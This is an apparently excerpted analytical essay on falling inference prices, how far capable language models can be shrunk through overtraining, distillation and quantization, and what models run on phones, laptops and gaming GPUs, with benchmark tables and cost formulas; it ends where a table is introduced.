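The price of a particular model says little about progress, because people soon move to better ones. Researchers therefore fix a level of performance and track the cheapest way to buy it. Their estimates differ enormously:

| Estimate | What they priced | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A million tokens from a model that matches an older model's score on one test | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
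| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole test at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Running a collection of tests at a given overall score | 73 times (median) |

Epoch AI chose a milestone on each of six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. For each milestone, it found the successively cheaper models that reached it and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 53% on GPQA Diamond and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Between those two models, the price fell by a factor of about 27 per year. The line fitted to all six models for this milestone gives a factor of 40 per year.

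The figure of 900 comes from a much shorter series. GPT-4o scored 53% on the same questions in May 2024 at $7.50, and Phi-4 matched it seven months later. The price fell about 63-fold in that time, and the fitted line gives an annual rate of nearly 900-fold. Only four models lie on the line. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used to complete a test. This matters because reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer. A model that costs a tenth as much per token but writes ten times as many saves nothing. They then fitted

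log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time,

where β₂ gives the yearly change in price at constant performance. Their main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, the fall was almost half as fast.

Gundlach and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI, and a later period, from April 2024 to November 2025. Epoch AI's data ran from April 2023 to March 2025, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), and so included more of the market's early days. Some of the gap also comes from mixing easy and hard milestones. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

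Ruiloba Portilla also counted tokens, but still got a median factor of 73 a year across separate trends for different score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. When he gave more weight to the trends with the smallest statistical errors, the factor rose to 32,000. Most of the increase came from one threshold, because its trend started from o1, OpenAI's expensive first reasoning model. Without that threshold, the weighted factor was 27.

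The estimate of 5 to 10 times seems the most useful for judging what a user pays to complete a task, because it accounts for the number of tokens used and is based on the most data. The higher estimates also reflect real price cuts, but mostly over short periods that began with an unusually expensive model.

### How much of the fall comes from smaller models

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in price into better hardware, stronger competition and better algorithms. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so they assume that its price stays close to the cost of running it. They estimate the effect of competition by dividing the price trend for closed models by the trend for open ones. They then divide the open-model trend by the fall in hardware prices and attribute the rest, a factor of about 3 a year, to better algorithms. This is more than either hardware or competition contributed.

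Smaller models don't have their own category. "Algorithms" covers everything technical except hardware, including better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and any saving from training a small model for longer so that it matches a large one. The factor of 3 is therefore an upper limit on what smaller models contributed, at least over this period and if the method's assumptions hold.

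Epoch AI's price table gives a rougher way to separate the effect of model size from other causes of falling prices, because some of its entries track models of the same size over time. The price of Llama 2-13B fell from $0.56 to $0.22 in the nine months to April 2024. Its size did not change, so hosts must have found cheaper ways to run it or accepted lower margins.

At GPT-3's level of performance, however, model size mattered a lot. In September 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Two years later, Meta's Llama 3.2-3B cost $0.08 per million tokens and scored 64% on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%. The price fell 250-fold, while the model shrank nearly sixtyfold. If price is roughly proportional to size, hardware, serving methods and margins explain only the remaining factor of about four.

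Longer training can't explain all of that shrinkage. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, GPT-3's loss is about 0.19 above the floor, while a model with 3 billion parameters would be 0.24 above it even with unlimited data. By this estimate, a model that size could not have matched GPT-3 with the methods and data used in the Chinchilla experiments, so better text and better training methods must also have contributed. Overtraining and algorithmic progress are hard to separate because developers adopted them together and each makes the other more useful.

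### Large and small models on the price list

A buyer can see the effect of size more directly by comparing models from one family:

| Larger model | Price per million tokens | Smaller model | Price per million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | $30 | GPT-5.4 mini (May 2026) | about $4 | about 7.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | $4.38 | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | $0.26 | 17 |
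| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | $2.19 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B (October 2024) | $0.07 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | $3.50 | Llama 3.1-8B (July 2024) | $0.10 | 35 |

The 2026 prices cover only output tokens, while the others average prompt and answer prices, so the dollar amounts in the first row aren't comparable with the rest. Epoch AI gives the 2026 figures by comparison with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot developed and sold at $4.00.

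The Llama row is useful for testing the theory because Meta published the models' sizes. The largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest and cost 35 times as much. The 70-billion-parameter version, at $0.72, fits this pattern. Hosted prices therefore rise almost in proportion to size, as the 2N rule suggests.

A closed model's price is a poor guide to its size because it includes an unknown profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges as gross margin, while Kimi's developer, Moonshot, sells close to cost. If that is right, Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than GPT-5.5 but probably larger than GPT-5.4 mini, which costs about the same.

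### Trillion-parameter models and longer answers

The largest open-weight models have not become small. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. It uses only 32 billion of them for each token, fewer than half as many as Llama 2-70B, so it is cheap to run for its quality. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, was trained on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio recommends if only active parameters are counted, but on less if all parameters are counted. Neither comparison is exact, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived the ratio from models that use every parameter for every token.

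Epoch AI's headline trend counts active parameters, so a large part of it reflects models that became cheaper to serve but no easier to fit on a laptop. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were the best value among open models at moderate and high cost, while ordinary models were better value only at the lowest levels of accuracy.

The trend also leaves out most of the best-known products, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish the sizes of their leading models. These companies have the most users and therefore the strongest reason to overtrain, but their prices show only that they sell cheaper versions alongside expensive ones.

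Meanwhile, each task takes more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending on inference. Less heavily trained models can need especially long answers. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million tokens to reach a GPQA Diamond score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,000. Even at a tenth of the price per token, the less heavily trained models would have cost more to reach that score.

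### Demand is growing faster than capacity

Providers' chips are still in use even though tokens have become cheaper. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce if all of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, about 40% of total computing capacity, ran Kimi K2.6. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000, because looking back over long texts takes so much time.

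Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow 3.4 times a year. Demand seemed to be growing about 10 times a year, judging by Google's token counts and an estimate for all providers. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as engineers at Apple or staff at Meta. The ranges for supply and demand overlap, so there was enough capacity for short requests but perhaps not for long ones, such as those from coding agents.

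These are weak measures of demand. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens came from small models, and a shift to small models would raise the count because each token costs less. Capacity has also grown faster than expected since then. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agents' workloads grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. The growth in capacity for agents' workloads is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

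Epoch AI expects that if the chip shortage continues, large models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones, leaving the largest for work such as coding, where customers will pay more. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive automated tasks, which will draw investment into efficient, specialised ones. Both forecasts fit the idea that heavy use favours small models. But a provider short of chips wants small models for its own servers, where it can still see how people use them.

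## How far a capable model can be shrunk

Small models raise an oversight problem only if they remain capable enough to be worth misusing. Cost limits how far a developer can shrink a model, and some abilities may be impossible for a small model to learn.

### The critical model size

In *Go smol or go home*, De Vries (2023) used the published Chinchilla formula to estimate how small a model can be and still match a Chinchilla-optimal one. De Vries put this "critical model size" at about 30% of the optimal size, where training takes twice as much compute. At 25%, it takes nearly three times as much. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for a critical size, because loss was still falling in their longest run, at 10,000 tokens per parameter.

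The two results are compatible. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss of a model with N parameters keeps falling toward E + A/N^α as the training data grows, but never reaches it. A larger model's loss can be below that limit, so the small model may never match it. De Vries described the critical size as a region of diminishing returns and didn't claim that progress stops at 30%.

The formula also has a hard limit at a smaller size. Here are both limits from the earlier shrinking equation for three sets of exponents, with sizes relative to the Chinchilla-optimal model with the same loss.

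| Exponents | Size at which training compute doubles | Size below which no amount of data suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Published Chinchilla fit | about 30% | about 10% |
| Corrected Chinchilla fit | about 34% | about 15% |
| Sardana and colleagues, all 47 runs | about 23% | about 4% |

Under all three, cost becomes a problem well before shrinking the model further becomes impossible. By the corrected exponents, a model trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter is about 19% of the size of the Chinchilla-optimal model it matches. That is above the hard limit of 15%, so even the longest run could not have shown whether the limit exists. Educating Silicon calculated that shrinking a model to 15% of the Chinchilla-optimal size would take almost 600,000 times the compute.

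These percentages apply only if training methods and data stay fixed, and improvements in either lower the loss at every size. The critical size limits how far a developer can shrink a model with today's methods, but it can't be used to predict what a model of that size will be able to do in five years.

### Rare tasks

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of the training data a small model fails to learn even with unlimited data.

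They began with a mixture of 32 simple prediction tasks, some common and some rare. Solving a task means learning a number of features, and a model of a given width has room for only so many. They proved that the best model keeps the features with the highest utility, which they define as

utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature to solving it.

A small model's capacity fills up with features of common tasks. This leaves too little room for rare tasks and for complex ones, whose solutions are spread over many features that each contribute little. A small model could learn any of these tasks if it were trained on that task alone, so the difficulty comes from competition for capacity.

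In another experiment, researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplied many examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small models learned part of the task, then lost it as updates for common tasks overwrote it. Larger models retained enough to build on when the task next appeared.

The team then tested language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed examples of two invented tasks into ordinary text. One task was comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock). The examples ranged in frequency from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks when examples were much rarer, and could solve examples they had not seen in training.

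Ruiloba Portilla cites this work as evidence of a critical size below which models cannot learn rare, complex tasks. The theory supports this for a fixed mixture of data. The evidence from language models is less direct because Huang and colleagues did not test overtrained ones, as they acknowledge. They also suggest that a developer might teach a rare task more cheaply by adding examples of it than by building a larger model.

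That last point matters a good deal for misuse, because someone with enough examples could train a small general-purpose model on a rare and dangerous skill it may lack. A model's small size limits how many different things it can do well, but gives much less assurance that it can't do any particular one of them.

### Facts take up space

Factual knowledge seems to be the hardest thing to fit into a small model, because a model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened the way it can work out a sum. Even if it can narrow the year down to about 500 possibilities, it still has to store around 9 bits of information to identify the right one.

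In earlier experiments, language models could store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 2 to 4 gigabytes of facts, so it must lose most of the detail in 15 trillion tokens of training text, which take up tens of thousands of gigabytes.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how factual knowledge depends on model size, using 1,400 questions that ranged from well-known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, so a model that is cheap to run still needs a lot of storage to hold many facts.

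Li also checked whether newer models store facts more efficiently. Researchers had estimated from general benchmarks that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Across 100 models with known release dates, Li found that the trend in factual knowledge among models of the same size was about a tenth as strong as that rate would predict, and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

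Small models have therefore been catching up with larger ones in reasoning but not in factual recall. This holds them back less when they can look facts up. A user can connect a local model to a search engine or a folder of documents, though the model still needs enough background knowledge to search for the right thing.

### gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 that allow a fairly direct comparison. The larger has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and the smaller has 21 billion, 3.6 billion of them active. The larger therefore has 5.6 times as many parameters in total but does only 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives these scores at the highest reasoning setting:

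| Test | Task | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | Competition mathematics | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | PhD-level science questions | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| HealthBench Hard | Difficult health conversations | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| Tau-bench Retail | Customer service using software tools | 67.8% | 54.8% |

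On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the larger model gets 16.8% right and the smaller one 6.7%. In mathematics the smaller model nearly matches the larger one, but only because it reasons at length, writing more than 20,000 tokens per problem on average. At the lowest reasoning setting, the larger model scores 50.4% on AIME 2025 and the smaller one 37.1%.

Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never stored, but tools sometimes can. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the larger model leads by 4 percentage points without tools and by 1.7 with them.

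On longer tasks, the smaller model nearly matches the larger one at fixing software but falls well behind in customer service, where it has to follow a shop's rules through a conversation. Ruiloba Portilla measured how much each model's score rises per extra token of reasoning. The larger model gained 5.15 times as much per token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a later version of the customer-service test. He suggests that the larger model makes better use of extra reasoning on harder tasks, although the order of the benchmarks fits this only roughly.

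In his data, the larger model scored higher on every benchmark, even where the smaller model's gain was steeper. The model card shows something similar on the older customer-service test, where moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting added 19.8 points for the smaller model and 18.4 for the larger, which stayed 13 points ahead. The measured gains are imprecise because each line is based on only three reasoning settings.

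The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute, far more than its extra active parameters would explain, so OpenAI probably also trained it on several times as much text. In one outside test, *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), the smaller model did better, averaging 67.7 over ten benchmarks against the larger model's 64.8. But the test's MMLU scores for the smaller and larger models were 69% and 66% respectively, far below the 85.3% and 90.0% that OpenAI reports, which suggests a problem with how the testers ran them.

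### Overtraining and fine-tuning

A base model usually needs fine-tuning before it is useful, and heavy overtraining can make fine-tuning less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions and compared the results. The model's developers had published these snapshots from different points in its training.

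Before fine-tuning, more pre-training always helped. After fine-tuning, the model trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on some general tests. Overall, it was no better than a snapshot taken halfway through pre-training, at 1.5 trillion tokens.

To find out why, the researchers trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and at some point the growing damage outweighs the benefit of the extra training.

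The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B, which was also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model. A fair test would require training a 7-billion-parameter model on around 20 trillion tokens.

Later work attributes much of the harm to the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each training step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training because this improves the base model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) reproduced the harm in several models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from fine-tuning jumped when the developers began to lower the learning rate. The paper calls this evidence correlational, but the amount of data alone doesn't easily explain the timing.

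Developers may be able to reduce how much of a model's earlier ability is lost in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate preserved more of it. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens in the ordinary way, then used the last 50 billion tokens to train it to perform well even when its parameters shift slightly. When they fine-tuned the model on mathematics, it lost 31% less of its general ability than it would have without this method.

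Overtraining can be worthwhile despite the harm. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, overtrained models stayed ahead after fine-tuning. The harm affects anyone who adapts the model, including someone trying to teach it a dangerous skill, but a loss of a few percent would hardly stop them.

### Overtraining and quantization

People who run a model on their own hardware often quantize it to save memory. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and found that quantization after training did more harm to heavily trained ones. They described the increase in loss as

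δ = C × (D^a/N^b) × e^(−P/c),

where P is the number of bits per parameter after quantization and a, b, c and C are constants fitted to the data. Since a and b came out similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter. Each bit removed also multiplies it by the same factor. Extra data improves the original model by less and less while the damage keeps growing, so eventually more training makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a heavily trained model packs more information into each parameter, so rounding destroys more.

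That would be a problem for overtrained models on phones, but the learning rate also seems to affect quantization error. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) examined six families of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the error stayed nearly constant over about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell.

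They also repeated part of the experiment of Kumar and colleagues with two learning-rate schedules. When the rate fell gradually throughout training, quantization did more damage after longer runs, as in the original experiment. When the rate stayed constant until a short final drop, the damage grew more slowly with longer training in a model with 70 million parameters and hardly at all in one with 160 million. The effect that Kumar and colleagues attributed to the amount of data therefore seems to come largely from the schedule.

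Averaging several versions of a model also reduced the damage, and the training method of Watts and colleagues cut it by 40% at 4 bits. OpenAI stored most of the parameters of both gpt-oss models at about 4 bits during later training, so that the models could adapt to the lower precision.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation gives a small model more to learn from in each token. In ordinary training, the text supplies only one correct next token. If the text reads "she poured a cup of tea", "coffee" is treated as just as wrong as "gravel". In distillation, a larger model, the teacher, supplies a probability for every possible token, perhaps 50% for "tea", 35% for "coffee" and almost nothing for "gravel". The small model, or student, learns to match all these probabilities, so it also learns that "coffee" was plausible.

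Researchers don't agree on exactly why this works. One explanation is that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information about how words relate. Another is that they smooth out the randomness in a writer's choice of words.

For *Distillation Scaling Laws*, researchers at Apple trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. With a modest amount of data, a student did better than the same model trained on raw text, but with enough data, ordinary training did as well or better. Distillation therefore gets a small model to a given level with less data but, at least as measured by loss, does not raise the limit set by the model's size. Students sometimes did worse with a better teacher if it was much more capable than they were.

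The teacher also adds to the cost. If the student has N_S parameters and learns from D_S tokens, and the teacher has N_T parameters and trained on D_T tokens, the total is roughly

6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T.

The middle term is the compute needed to run the teacher over the student's training text. For an 8-billion-parameter student with a 70-billion-parameter teacher, this is about three times the compute needed to train the student. A developer who trained a teacher only to make one student would do better to train the small model directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will have other uses, as is usually the case for a company that sells a large model.

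A developer can also train a student on text the teacher has written, such as worked solutions. The teacher can write as many examples of a rare task as the developer wants, so this method may avoid part of the problem Huang and colleagues describe.

### Compressing a large model

People with limited memory want the best model that fits, whether or not the developer trained it at that size. Memory that holds an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits can hold a 32-billion-parameter one at 4 bits. If the larger model starts out much better and loses only a little in quantization, it will still be better afterwards. Kumar and colleagues' formula supports this, since it predicts that quantization degrades larger models less for a given amount of training data.

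This is a fair objection to comparing only models at full precision, but there is still a case for overtraining, because a developer can quantize an overtrained model too. The 32-billion-parameter model also does four times as much arithmetic per token, which matters for a provider with many users or on a phone with a small battery. The cheapest good model may well combine longer training, distillation and quantization.

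Distillation and compression both start from a large model, so the makers of small models may depend on access to large ones. If AI companies stopped releasing their largest models and prevented outsiders from training on their outputs, small models would probably improve more slowly. Small models already in circulation would be unaffected, and developers could still use existing open-weight models as teachers. The Apple results also suggest that a developer without a teacher could often train an equally capable small model by spending more on data and compute.

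The dependence could weaken further if developers can use models to train successors of the same size. Ruiloba Portilla describes a loop in which a model reasons at length to produce good solutions and developers train a better model of similar size on them. Falling inference prices make such solutions cheaper to produce, though he found no direct evidence that companies are running the full loop.

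## What runs on phones, laptops and single graphics cards

A person can run a model locally only if it fits in the device's memory and generates text fast enough to be useful. Simple arithmetic predicts both fairly well.

### Memory

memory needed = N × b/8 + working memory

Here b is the number of bits per parameter, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from April 2026, has 27 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each it takes up 54 gigabytes, more than the 32 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090.

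At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 13.5 gigabytes, but 4-bit builds usually keep some parameters at higher precision and also store scaling factors. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) puts a good 4-bit build at 18 gigabytes, or 5.3 bits per parameter. PrismML, which compresses models, released two much smaller versions of this one in July 2026. The first takes up 5.9 gigabytes, and each of its parameters is −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scaling factor that a group of parameters shares. The second allows only −1 and 1 and takes up 3.9 gigabytes.

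Working memory mostly holds data about each token the model has read or written, and the amount per token depends heavily on the model's design. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* gives 52 kilobytes per token for Meta's Muse Glimmer, 64 for Qwen3.6 27B and 840 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. At those rates, a 10,000-token conversation needs up to half a gigabyte with Muse Glimmer and up to 8.6 gigabytes with Gemma.

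Actual memory use can be lower, because some layers of a model keep only recent text. In Muse Glimmer, 13 of the 52 layers keep the whole text and the other 39 keep only the last 2,048 tokens. A text of 131,000 tokens therefore takes about 1.8 gigabytes of working memory, compared with about 7 gigabytes if every layer kept the whole text, at 52 kilobytes per token.

### Speed

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

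To write one token, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory. The RTX 5090 can read 1,792 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about 100 tokens a second with the 18-gigabyte build of the 27-billion-parameter model.

Real speeds are somewhat lower. Meta's download page for the compressed model, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists speeds measured for one user with a 16.8-gigabyte build. The laptop bandwidths here come from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article about Apple's MacBook Pro.

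| Chip | Bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Upper limit (tokens a second) | Meta's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 107 | 74.9 |
| Apple M5 Max | 614 | 37 | 26.6 |
| Apple M4 Max | 546 | 33 | 23.7 |

All three reach 70–73% of the limit, so as a rule of thumb, actual speed is about 70% of what the formula gives. This overestimates the speed of extremely compressed models. On the RTX 5090, PrismML reports up to 134 tokens a second for its 5.9-gigabyte version, against a limit of 304, and up to 163 for its 3.9-gigabyte version, against a limit of 459. The smaller version reads a third less data but runs only about a fifth faster, probably because work other than reading the parameters takes the same time however small they are.

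Expensive hardware gives a single user less extra speed than its price suggests. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) estimates speeds for a 70-billion-parameter model that takes up 38 gigabytes. A laptop chip with 400 gigabytes a second of bandwidth could generate 10 or 11 tokens a second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, could generate about 90, but costs twenty times as much. The H100 is worth its price when it can serve many users at once.

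Ten tokens a second is faster than most people read, but slow for a model that reasons at length. At that speed, the smaller gpt-oss model would take over half an hour to generate the 20,000 tokens it needs for a competition problem. A computer without a suitable graphics card is slower still. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on two ordinary processors. A desktop chip from 2022 took 18 seconds to produce the first token and then generated 2.36 tokens a second. A laptop chip from 2018 took 85 seconds and then generated 0.62 a second. The paper recommends such machines for overnight jobs like summarising documents.

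One common way to generate text faster on the same hardware is to use a mixture-of-experts model, because the chip reads only the active parameters for each token. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model generates 8 to 12 tokens a second on an M4 Max, while gpt-oss-120b generates 40 to 60. The design suits laptops with plenty of memory but modest memory bandwidth.

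The other is speculative decoding, in which a small extra model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. This is faster because the chip reads the parameters once for several tokens. Quality doesn't suffer, because the main model rejects any draft tokens that don't match its own predictions. Muse Glimmer's drafter proposes 16 tokens at a time. Meta found that it raised the speed on the RTX 5090 from 74.9 to 233.4 tokens a second, well above the limit in the table. On the M4 Max the speed rose only from 23.7 to 37.8, perhaps because checking many tokens at once takes a lot of arithmetic, which laptop chips do more slowly.

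### Models released for personal hardware

Phones have the tightest memory limit. One app can't use all the memory on a 12-gigabyte phone. PrismML puts an app's share at about 6 gigabytes on an iPhone, and both the model and its working memory have to fit in that.

This is why phone makers build such small models into their devices. Edge0 (2026), a company that makes models for personal devices, reports that Apple's model has about 3 billion parameters and that two versions of Google's Gemini Nano have 1.8 and 3.25 billion. At 4 bits, 3 billion parameters take up 1.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for other apps. Apple's model comes with the device, so the owner doesn't have to choose or install it, and its weights are not public. Edge0 notes that Apple did not design it for long, independent tasks that need general knowledge.

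People who want something more capable have to download it. The main choices in 2026 include these:

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Suitable device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | about 4 billion "effective" | at least 2 GB at 4 bits, by the formula | Phone |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | about 6 GB at 4 bits, by the formula | Ordinary laptop |
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit | 27 billion | 3.9 GB (company figure) | iPhone 17 Pro |
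| Muse Glimmer 30B | 29.6 billion | about 17 GB (company figure) | Graphics card with 24 GB |
| Edge0-145B | 145 billion (10 billion active) | 29 GB at peak (company figure) | High-end laptop |

Google's Gemma 4 family comes in five sizes, from models for phones to one with 31 billion parameters. The "E" in the model name E4B means the parameter count leaves out some parameters that don't have to be in the fastest memory.

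Bonsai 27B shows what it costs to squeeze a large model onto a phone. PrismML tested its versions and the original Qwen3.6 27B on 15 benchmarks:

| Skill | Original, 54 GB | 5.9 GB version | 3.9 GB version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Using software tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
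| Understanding images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |

The company says tool use "stays within a few points" of the original, but the phone version loses 14 points on tool use. An agent that works through dozens of steps has to use tools correctly each time, so this loss probably matters more than the 3.6 points lost in mathematics. But a phone could not hold the original, so the right comparison is with other models of about 4 gigabytes.

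Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026. The company distilled it from Muse Spark, a larger closed model, to carry out tasks on a user's own computer. According to Meta, compressing it to 17 gigabytes lowered its average score on 15 benchmarks by 1.0%, and compressing it to 20 gigabytes lowered the score by 0.2%. Muse Glimmer fixed 76.0% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. A year earlier, OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, which has four times as many parameters, though the companies may have set up the test differently. In Meta's own comparison with Qwen3.6 27B, Muse Glimmer scores higher on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use (75.5 to 62.5), but lower on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer (65.9 to 75.6). Raschka notes that it ranks slightly behind Qwen3.6 on an independent index.

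Edge0-145B, from November 2026, departs most from the memory formula because it doesn't keep all its parameters in memory. The graphics processor's memory holds the most-used experts, ordinary memory holds a library of about 40 gigabytes, and another 48 gigabytes of vocabulary data stay on disk until needed. Edge0 reports more than 80 tokens a second on a laptop. It also reports running a 35-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 18 Pro Max at 37 tokens a second, in about 2.5 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits those parameters would take up 17.5 gigabytes, so most of them must stay in the phone's storage.

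These are the company's own figures, and they aren't fully consistent. The library takes up 40 gigabytes of ordinary memory, but the peak for the whole model is given as 29 gigabytes, so the peak presumably leaves something out. However, if outside tests confirm the speeds, memory will restrict phones much less than it has so far, at least for mixture-of-experts models.

Better models have mattered more than better hardware, at least on laptops. The most memory available in a MacBook Pro was 128 gigabytes in both May 2024 and May 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* looked for the best open-weight model that would run on that machine at 5 tokens a second or more. Over the two years, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10, for Llama 3-70B, to 47, for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, most of which an independent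 developer had compressed to about 2 bits each. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and took up only 15 gigabytes in the build the article used.

The article calls this a doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 on a test index doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20. The scores also come from full-precision models running on servers. The article estimates that a 4-bit copy typically scores 1 to 3 points lower, and that the heavier compression of DeepSeek V4 Flash lowers its score slightly more. Because only one point separates the two models' full-precision scores, Qwen3.6 27B may well be the better model on a laptop.

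### What a million tokens costs at home

The cost of running a model on one's own card depends mostly on how busy the card is. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) states the relation for a server with eight data-centre chips, but it holds for any machine:

cost per million tokens = cost per second / (tokens per second / 10⁶)

The cost per second includes the purchase price spread over the machine's life, and an idle machine goes on losing value.

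Tokens can be very cheap when a graphics card is fully loaded. In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), a small model on one RTX 5090 processed 7,473 queries at a combined 17,700 tokens a second. The card rented for $0.37 an hour, or $0.0058 per million tokens. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested models with 8 to 27 billion parameters on three gaming cards handling 4 to 256 requests at a time. They put electricity at $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, and the total including hardware at about $0.02 to $0.09.

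One person can't use the full capacity of a card like this. Muse Glimmer takes 3.7 hours to generate a million tokens at 74.9 a second. If the card draws its full 575 watts at Knoop and Holtmann's electricity price of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $0.26. If the user also buys the card for $2,000 and runs it two hours a day for two years, it produces 394 million tokens, and the purchase adds about $5.10 per million. Speculative decoding cuts the total to about $1.70 per million.

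The hosted prices in the next table are for output tokens. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) gives the June 2026 list prices for OpenAI's models, and *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* gives the hosting company Groq's price for Llama 3.1-8B.
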